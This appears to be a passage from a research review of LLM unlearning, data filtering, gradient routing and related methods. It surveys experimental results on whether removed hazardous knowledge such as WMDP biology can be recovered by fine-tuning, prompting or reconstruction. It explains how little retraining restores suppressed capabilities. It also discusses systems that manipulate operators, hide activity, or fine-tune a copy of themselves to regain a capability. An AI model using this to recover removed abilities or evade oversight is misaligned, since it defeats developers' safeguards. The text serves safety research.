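Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten.

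### Comparing the model with a newcomer

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small networks whose skills they controlled. One network learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a, so it could answer correctly by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. After this fine-tuning it counted a's badly, but if the fine-tuning had used small steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the old skill. They call the added part a *wrapper*, a small change on top of an ability that is otherwise intact.

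They also trained small language models on simple stories, some of which had a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists, then retrained them to write twists again. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen a story with a twist, which served as the newcomer that the relearning ratio requires.

In one variant, both models began by putting a twist in 12% of their stories, but only the first had previously been able to write twists well. After 30 steps of training, the first model put a twist in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the second model had caught up. The first model therefore passed 50% within 30 steps, while the second needed more than 300, so the relearning ratio at that level is about 0.1 or less.

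The percentages are noisy. Another variant went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%. Nearly all the figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The fine-tuning had also barely worked in some variants, where up to 69% of the stories still had twists before the retraining began. But every variant was ahead of the newcomer both after 30 steps and after 300.

### Return after unrelated training

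Jain and colleagues retrained their models on the capability they had removed. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also used material that did not contain the missing knowledge. They started with a version of Zephyr-7B in which RMU had lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, then fine-tuned it on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition does not overlap with the forget set. The score rose to 61.6%, recovering about 92% of the loss. Ten harmless passages can't contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

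A model trained with NPO saw its score rise from 29.5% to 52.7% after the same treatment. Łucki and colleagues also tested a model trained only to refuse such questions, and its score rose from 27.9% to 57.0%. RMU's effect was thus easier to undo than that of refusal training, which does not aim to remove knowledge. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models fully recovered.

A capability can return even when the system has no use for it, though Byrnes expected usefulness to be the cause. The ten examples did not reward the model for knowing about pathogens, but the knowledge came back as a side effect. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own customer records could accidentally restore a suppressed capability, and it wouldn't notice unless it tested for that capability again.

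### Teaching some facts and testing others

When researchers retrain a model on the forget set, they cannot easily tell whether it is recovering the facts or learning them anew. Deeb and Roger addressed this by splitting the facts. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events, retrained it on four fifths of those dates and tested it only on the remaining fifth. Learning that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 does not help a model work out when *Pac-Man* came out. If the model nevertheless improves on the held-out dates, the retraining has undone whatever was blocking them rather than taught them.

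They ran this test mainly on Llama 3, in the version with eight billion weights. Besides the dates, they used questions from MMLU and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. In each case they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

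The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Harsher unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU strongly enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, accuracy on the held-out dates was still high after retraining.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model reaches 57% after retraining, for a recovery rate of 57/65, or 88%. Both models would get 25% by guessing, so the unlearned model has regained 32 of the 40 points that reflect knowledge, which is still 80%.

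Deeb and Roger used a set of invented birthdays as a control. When they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays on four fifths of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining itself taught it almost nothing about the held-out facts. They then taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and made it unlearn them. This time the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Guessing alone gives a rate of at least 25%, so the model recovered very little under the first two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Many unlearning studies use invented facts that the researchers have just added to a model, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from a model's original training.

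Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test can detect facts known to remain in a model. They taught a model the birthdays with the later half of its layers frozen, then ran the unlearning with the earlier half frozen, so the birthdays had to remain in the earlier half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on them to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each one were blocked in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate does not prove removal.

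The method also works only for facts that are independent of one another, so it does not apply to manipulation, which is a skill. If researchers retrain a model on half of a set of programming problems and it then solves the other half, it may have recovered its old skill or learned to program from the examples, so Deeb and Roger exclude skills. To study a skill, researchers need a newcomer, as in the experiment with plot twists.

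### Methods from 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to undo. The representations of different texts vary a great deal in a few directions, the *dominant components*, and only slightly in a large number of others, the *minor components*. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, which carry what many texts have in common. Retraining on similar texts then changes these back, often by more than 90%. They estimate the share of a change that retraining reverses as

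$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. If $c\sigma^2T$ is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is only 0.03, and retraining reverses 3%. By this formula, a hundred times as many steps would reverse the minor change as well. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this would not happen, because the training signals for minor components largely cancel out across examples.

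*Minor component unlearning* (MCU) subtracts the dominant part of each representation before calculating the forget term, which pushes the changes into the minor part. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's design, adding MCU to RMU alone made little difference to the hazardous knowledge. After retraining, the model scored 53.9% on cybersecurity, compared with 54.6% without MCU.

It did better when combined with two techniques that Sondej and Yang published in 2025. *MLP Breaking* trains the layers of neurons to respond to the texts to be forgotten with outputs unrelated to the ones they used to produce. *Collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR) removes the dominant directions from each weight update.

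| Accuracy in % (guessing gives 25) | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU, after retraining | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking, after retraining | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR, after retraining | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, after retraining | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

With all three techniques, retraining recovered about a fifth of the model's above-chance knowledge of cybersecurity, a seventh of the dates and almost none of the biology. The model's MMLU score fell by just over one point at most. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested in 2024.

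However, most of the improvement comes from CIR. In biology, CIR lowered the score after retraining by 29 points, and MCU lowered it by another 3. Xiao and colleagues also emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 to 5.7 points in cybersecurity. About half of that narrowing occurred because the model with MCU scored higher before retraining (25.9% instead of 20.2%). MCU can also make the result worse if its settings are wrong. When it removed only two directions in biology, instead of the usual eight, the score after retraining was 36.7%, higher than without MCU.

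Choi and colleagues keep the objective but change how each training step updates the weights. Standard optimizers adjust each weight separately, but their method, spectral unlearning, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient matrix into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. The update then follows $UV^{\top}$, without the strengths, so that weak directions change as much as strong ones. They approximate this update because computing it exactly would take too long for a large model.

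On WMDP, spectral updates improved RMU only slightly. The biology score fell from 30.8% to 30.3%, and the MMLU score rose from 53.9% to 54.8%. Gradient difference improved more, with its MMLU score rising from 45.3% to 50.8%. None of these models had been retrained when they were scored.

Choi and colleagues tested retraining on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. They had a model unlearn a tenth of the collection, then retrained it on a random tenth of what it had unlearned. They measured *extraction strength*, which is high if the model needs only the first few words of an answer to produce the rest. After retraining, extraction strength was lower with spectral updates than with ordinary ones for all three unlearning objectives they tried (gradient difference, NPO and RMU). With spectral updates and NPO, it stayed close to that of a model that had never seen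 the unlearned answers. Comparison with such a model is a better test of removal than a low score alone. But the model had learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such knowledge is easier to remove than what a model learns in its original training.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, studied how to remove toxic language, which is closer to a skill than a list of dates is. In their method, a small second network classifies the language model's representation of each piece of text as coming from a toxic or a harmless passage. The language model is trained until the second network can no longer distinguish the two. The researchers then retrained the resulting models on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, and report that their method resisted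 this retraining better than earlier methods, including RMU and NPO. They used GPT-2 and a two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma, both very small by current standards.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Some developers train models to resist later fine-tuning. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced *Tampering Attack Resistance* (TAR). During training, TAR simulates attempts to fine-tune the model and adjusts the weights so that these attempts achieve little. Deeb and Roger note that Tamirisa's paper showed TAR to be vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of low-compute methods that includes LoRA.

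Researchers tested *RepNoise*, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material, on a model supplied by its developers. They tried a wide range of training settings. With the best settings, the protected model did as well on held-out questions as the original model did after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues likewise concluded in 2024 that the durability of such protections depends on how one tests them.

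A developer may therefore find that relearning takes a lot of training simply because the test used unsuitable settings. The relevant measure is how much training the most efficient method needs, and a failed attempt shows only that one method did not work. If no efficient method existed, the capability would be as hard to regain as if the model had never had it, even with the information still in the weights. A system that just keeps learning as it works does not search for an efficient method, so tamper-resistant training might be better at preventing accidental recovery than at stopping a determined person.

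## Can a capability be kept from forming in the first place?

If a model never learned a capability, fine-tuning has nothing to restore, so anyone who wants it has to teach it from the beginning.

### Systems that do not model people

In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant proposed a very broad version of this idea. They argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more work into powerful systems with no model of what people want or how they think and behave.

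One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons concerns checking a system's work. Suppose engineers want a system to design the public transport for a new city, and they first test it on an invented city, where its design looks good. A system that has no model of people could make a bad design look good only by accident, but one that has a model of the engineers may have found a design they would approve rather than one that works. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

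Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say that 20% of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

If the system learns what the reviewers like and they now approve 60% of the bad designs, the share falls to 27%. Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. Engineers who keep rejecting designs and debugging the system will tend to end up with a version that gets past them, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker.

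Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programming error reverses a system's goal, it is better for that goal to be about puzzles than about human preferences. A system that goes wrong can also hide its activity or manipulate its operators more easily if it understands their psychology. They think a system with accurate models of people needs only a small change to start manipulating them.

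They acknowledged several difficulties. Somebody has to turn vague wishes into exact tasks, and a system that doesn't model people can't help much with that. Even with a superb theorem prover, its owners would still have to work out how to use theorems to improve the world. Information about people also leaks in through tasks that seem neutral. The specification for a transport system has to include something about its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever designed it. Systems that model people may also perform better at some tasks.

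Garrabrant debated the proposal in 2021 with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. The main objection was that it rules out human oversight of a system's reasoning. If people inspect how a system reasons and train it to reason in ways they approve of, it will probably learn about those people to satisfy them. Garrabrant saw two separate risks, manipulation and uncorrected bad reasoning, and thought both deserved work. He favoured avoiding human models because far fewer people were working on it. Shah thought it much less likely that developers could succeed with very little human modelling, so he wanted more work on oversight, but he agreed it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

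If the objection is right, two of Byrnes's three approaches partly conflict. Developers who hide the existence of people from a system cannot also use people's reactions to teach it not to manipulate them. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah had experiments showing how much a system would learn from being overseen. Later experiments tested the narrower question of whether developers can leave one subject out of an otherwise ordinary language model.

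### Leaving a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and they measured that knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP.

The researchers first used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 biology papers, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few to need further checks, and the strong filter removed the rest. For the last stage of training, the researchers also tried a weaker filter, in which a small classifier checked the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. This filter removed 5% of the documents from that stage, compared with 9% for the strong filter, and the classifier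 took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning on ten harmless passages restored most of the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed. This difference is what one would expect if filtering leaves nothing to recover.

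O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities. However, even their unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP questions correctly, so the filters had less to prevent than they would in a stronger model. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in their input. The researchers also tried adding false biology papers to the training data, but this brought no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores.

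A filter that keeps or drops whole documents can miss short passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and aimed to keep them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. In their most thorough method, they replaced every medical token with a blank and did not train the model to predict it.

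The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. Token filtering also slightly reduced the largest model's knowledge of biology, but not of other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering was only slightly better than unlearning, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. This may be partly because medicine is a broader subject than biological weapons and comes up in many kinds of documents.

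### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

Filters also remove harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Gradient routing is an alternative in which developers keep the dangerous material in the training data but control which weights learn from it. After training, they delete those weights.

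*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Its first experiment on removing a capability used a model with 28 million weights that learned to write children's stories. The researchers tried to remove the model's ability to write stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the training data. They added extra neurons and trained the model so that selected words in the forest stories changed mainly those neurons. They then deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

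When the researchers labelled every forest story, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU once they corrected for the general damage it did to the model. But when they left some forest stories unlabelled, gradient routing did better than filtering. Cloud and colleagues explain this by *absorption*. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so they learn less about forests. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one part of the network, but that part also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

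They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights by routing twenty words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of dangerous biology papers. After a short repair and some retraining on two biology papers, the loss (the model's prediction error) was still higher than before, by 0.182 on the biology papers and 0.032 on ordinary text. The removal was therefore partly specific to biology, but retraining on two papers is a very light test.

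### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues developed a less disruptive version called *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. The usual training step then becomes

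$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\, m(w,x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w},$$

where the mask $m(w,x)$ is 0 if the example $x$ is a biology article and $w$ is not a reserved weight. Biology articles therefore change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers temporarily set the reserved weights to zero, so that the model learned to manage without them. They trained normally on the rest. At the end they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

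For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the data. Then they fine-tuned all four models on half biology and half other text until each predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. Each fine-tuning step contained about 260,000 biology tokens.

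| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens | Steps relative to the weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.15 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 1.00 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.08 |

The SGTM model needed 350 steps, seven times as many as the RMU model's 50. This ratio depends as much on RMU's weakness as on SGTM's strength. If the RMU model had needed only 5 steps, the ratio would have been 70, even though SGTM had removed no more biology.

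The relearning ratio avoids this problem because it compares a model with a newcomer. Of the two filtered models, the weakly filtered one is the fairer newcomer, since it was also trained on the articles on medicine and chemistry. Measured against it, SGTM has a ratio of 1.08 and counts as removal, while RMU has a ratio of 0.15 and does not. The extra 8% probably means little, because the SGTM model was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose general performance was equally poor, the two relearned biology at about the same rate.

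Even complete removal does not make biology hard to relearn. The whole Wikipedia collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the model regained its old level after fine-tuning on two thirds as many. Including the other half of the mixture, it processed about 184 million tokens. Using the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, the computation comes to

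$$6 \times 254\,\text{million} \times 184\,\text{million} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{17}\ \text{operations}.$$

A chip that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish the retraining in about 47 minutes, and anyone can download Wikipedia for free. Larger models take more computation to retrain, but not a prohibitive amount. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 27 times as many weights on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours, using two processors. Having to train on 92 million tokens would deter someone who lacked suitable text or access to the weights, but it would hardly slow down a system that had both and a reason to use them.

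SGTM also slows learning in other subjects. Shilov and colleagues measured this by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. It would need about 5% less than SGTM used on general subjects, and 38% less on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For that second group, the figure was 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one. Filtering improved performance on general subjects, because the researchers used the time saved on biology to train on other articles.

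SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a separate test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small English and Spanish model. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but after the deletion the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. This leakage from unlabelled data was smaller in larger models, across a range of 8 to 64 million weights.

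### Larger models and several modules

Shilov and colleagues called their results a proof of concept because their models were far smaller than commercial ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, GRAM, in models with up to 5 billion weights. Each model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always trained that subject's module and sometimes the rest of the model. Operators could then switch each module on or off.

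GRAM performed about as well as training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects, using a fifth of the training compute. With half of the labels missing, it did considerably better than filtering. Among models with 800 million weights, the filtered models still performed as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for GRAM.

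GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their relearning test used about half a million tokens, which was enough to reverse most of the effect of an unlearning method but is less than a hundredth of what the Wikipedia model needed to relearn biology. Roland and colleagues expect more training to bring back part of the capability, even in filtered models. They have not tested how well the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

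GRAM gives designers something close to the module in Byrnes's example, with a known location and function. Deleting that module probably removes much more of the capability than deleting weights from an ordinary model would. But if the module is only switched off, a system that can switch it back on regains the capability immediately, without relearning it.

Many recent language models are *mixtures of experts*. Their layers contain many small networks (experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masking to these models. Hazardous text trains only a set of removable experts, while general text trains only the original experts and is never routed to the removable ones. Training on general text this way should make the hazardous knowledge in the original experts fade. The parts of the model that process every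 token stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain after the removable experts are gone.

### Teaching a fresh network

A developer who has already trained a model on everything can copy only the capabilities it wants into a new network. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models, but *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used it to leave a capability out of the student.

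They first tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacked a capability would remove that capability. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model, and a new network with random weights, to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical to its own. When they then taught all three models Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same happened when they used multiplication and division instead of Korean. So models could give nearly identical answers even though only one still had the basis for the skill.

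In practice a developer has no perfectly filtered model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the original model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. This student relearned the missing skill more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method's success depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU had damaged addition and subtraction and left some ability to multiply and divide, and distilling from the resulting model gave less robust results.

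Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it through distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha$ at 0 nothing changes, and with both numbers at 1 the student starts from random weights. More damage made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

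Results were weaker on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures. This slowed relearning but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of some other methods. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only a tiny fraction of the text that Google had.

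### What developers use, and what they can separate

Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as a safety measure. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering had explained exactly what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether commercial models resist relearning as well as the experimental ones. Roland and colleagues have not tried GRAM in a commercial system and warn that developers may not want the extra complexity.

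The experiments also used subjects that are fairly easy to separate from other text. Virology has its own vocabulary, and Korean has its own alphabet. Manipulation is harder to separate because it uses the same words as advice, courtship and customer service. Rathi and Radford note that a model without medical training can learn to refuse medical questions because the words are unfamiliar, whereas a model trained without toxic language has still seen the words that insults use.

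Cloud and colleagues call capabilities *entangled* if they depend on some of the same knowledge or computation, and accept that removing one may unavoidably harm the other. To comfort a grieving customer, a model has to predict how she will react to what it says. It has to make the same kind of prediction to pressure her into buying something. Developers could filter sales manuals and records of fraud out of the training data, but to keep a model from learning how people respond to flattery, guilt or fear, they would also have to remove most novels and probably most letters.

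## Can a system work out what it was never taught?

Suppose developers remove every mayonnaise recipe from a cooking system's training data. There are four ways the system could still learn to make mayonnaise.

- **Inference.** Other texts mention that vegans avoid mayonnaise, that the oil goes in slowly and that the sauce can split. Together these remarks reveal much of the recipe, though none of them does so alone.
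- **Composition.** The system can whisk oil and vinegar into a dressing, and it knows that egg yolk keeps oil and water from separating. It combines the two.
- **Trial and feedback.** It makes one batch after another, and somebody tells it which ones taste right.
- **Looking it up.** It opens a cookbook.

All four count as reconstruction because the system retains no part of the recipe, but each needs different safeguards. For example, cutting off internet access keeps the system from finding a cookbook but doesn't stop it from experimenting with eggs.

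### Inferring a hidden fact

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied whether a language model can infer a censored fact from hints that remain scattered across its training documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One document, for example, gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. No document gave the place's real name.

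A single distance puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two points, and a third rules one of them out. Together the documents identify Paris, although no single document does. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km so that the model could not copy the location of a near neighbour, and they added noise to the distances.

They then asked the model which city it was, without showing it the distances again or letting it write out any reasoning. Over ten training runs, each with five hidden cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When they asked what people eat in the city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, the model gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

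The other four tasks were more abstract.

| Training documents | What GPT-3.5 had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single coin flips | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but its probabilities showed in 22 of 24 runs whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The rule, such as "add 14" | Right for most of the simple rules, weaker on more complex ones |
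| Outputs of two unnamed functions, mixed together | Which two functions | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The hidden values | 80% average probability on the right values |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Training GPT-3.5 on the documents worked better than putting up to 200 of them in its prompt. Reasoning step by step about the documents in the prompt might have helped the model a lot, but the researchers did not allow it.

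The experiment differs from censorship because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, its location and its food, and only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. A model that has never read about a particular virus has nothing comparable to connect a label to. Nearly all of the experiment's documents also contained evidence, whereas ordinary training text would mix the same evidence with many irrelevant pages. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge in this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that larger models may do better, but the two could also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

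### Building a forbidden skill from permitted ones

Knowledge that developers want to remove may follow from knowledge they want to keep. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that knows six features of animals. In this model, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is anything big and striped that gallops. Even if the developers remove the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can bring it back by asking about a big, striped cat, because the model still has every part of the definition. The developers could prevent this by also removing "striped", but then the model would no longer recognise a zebra.

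The same could happen with a dangerous subject. Even if developers delete every text that mentions bombs from the training data, a user could still describe a substance by its properties without naming it. A model that reasons well and still knows enough chemistry might work out the rest.

Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*: a prompt reintroduces knowledge that the model has lost or never had. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the model after unlearning and $x$ a question about the removed subject, the user looks for a prompt such that

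$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + x) \approx M(x).$$

Their paper is an argument and contains no experiments. The animal example also makes composition look easier than it often is, because the tiger in it is just a combination of features. Someone can understand flour, yeast and heat and still not know how to combine them into good bread.

Treutlein and colleagues found a little evidence on composition in their function experiments. They asked GPT-3.5 to combine functions it had learned separately, either by feeding the output of one into another or by adding and subtracting them. The arithmetic was very simple, and the researchers had trained the model on such combinations of other functions, but it beat the baseline by only 6% on the first task and 20% on the second.

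Some kinds of skill may require more composition than others. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered biology out of their training data, suspect that filtering can durably prevent only precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and not propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and a series of examples in the prompt could bring out the unwanted behaviour.

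Manipulation probably includes both. How a particular investment fraud works is precise knowledge, which a filter might keep out. But a good customer-service system already has most of what it needs to press a hesitant customer until she signs.

### Supplying the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when a filtered model gets the missing material in its prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version a model saw only the question, and in the "open-book" version it also saw the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version.

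The test was easy by design. Claude had instructions to write questions that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. A good score therefore shows that the model can find an answer in a passage, but it is little evidence of whether the model could plan laboratory work from many papers.

*Circuit breaking*, a form of further training, protected against this better than filtering did. It changes the model's internal representations of dangerous text so that they no longer resemble the originals, and keeps its representations of harmless text the same. Models with this protection struggled to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. But no model's protection held when it was fine-tuned on dangerous text and then given an open-book test. An agent that could search for papers and fine-tune a copy of itself could carry out both steps without an outside attacker.

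The researchers point out that a person who can search for dangerous text doesn't need a model to do it, so the model may add little. This is some reassurance about human misuse, but much less about a system that acts on its own, because the system itself gains the ability.

Leaving knowledge out of a model can be useful even if a prompt can supply it. A company could keep sensitive biology information in a separate database and let the model consult it only for users the company trusts. This works as long as the company controls what the model can read.

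Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. They expect these filters to be imperfect. Whether a question is dangerous can depend on its context, and a user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. A user can even learn from a refusal which of several chemical recipes is worth pursuing.

### Learning from results alone

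A system may not need text on a subject if it can practise. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known example, DeepMind's AlphaZero. The researchers gave the program the rules of chess but no human games.

AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program uses these to search through possible continuations and then picks a move, playing both sides. At the end of the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

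$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ the network's estimate of it. The middle term is large if the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ differ from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the moves that the search came to favour. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ from growing too large. Since searching usually finds better moves than the network's first impression, each round of training gives the next search a better starting point.

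AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion chess program. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It also rediscovered much of what human players had worked out, including the twelve openings they play most often.

Chess suits a self-taught program about as well as any task could. The rules state exactly what each move does, so the program can try millions of moves without an opponent who tires or becomes suspicious. Every game ends in an undisputed result. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. These conditions let Silver and colleagues generate games on 5,000 specialised chips and train the program on about 2.9 billion positions, in 700,000 batches of 4,096.

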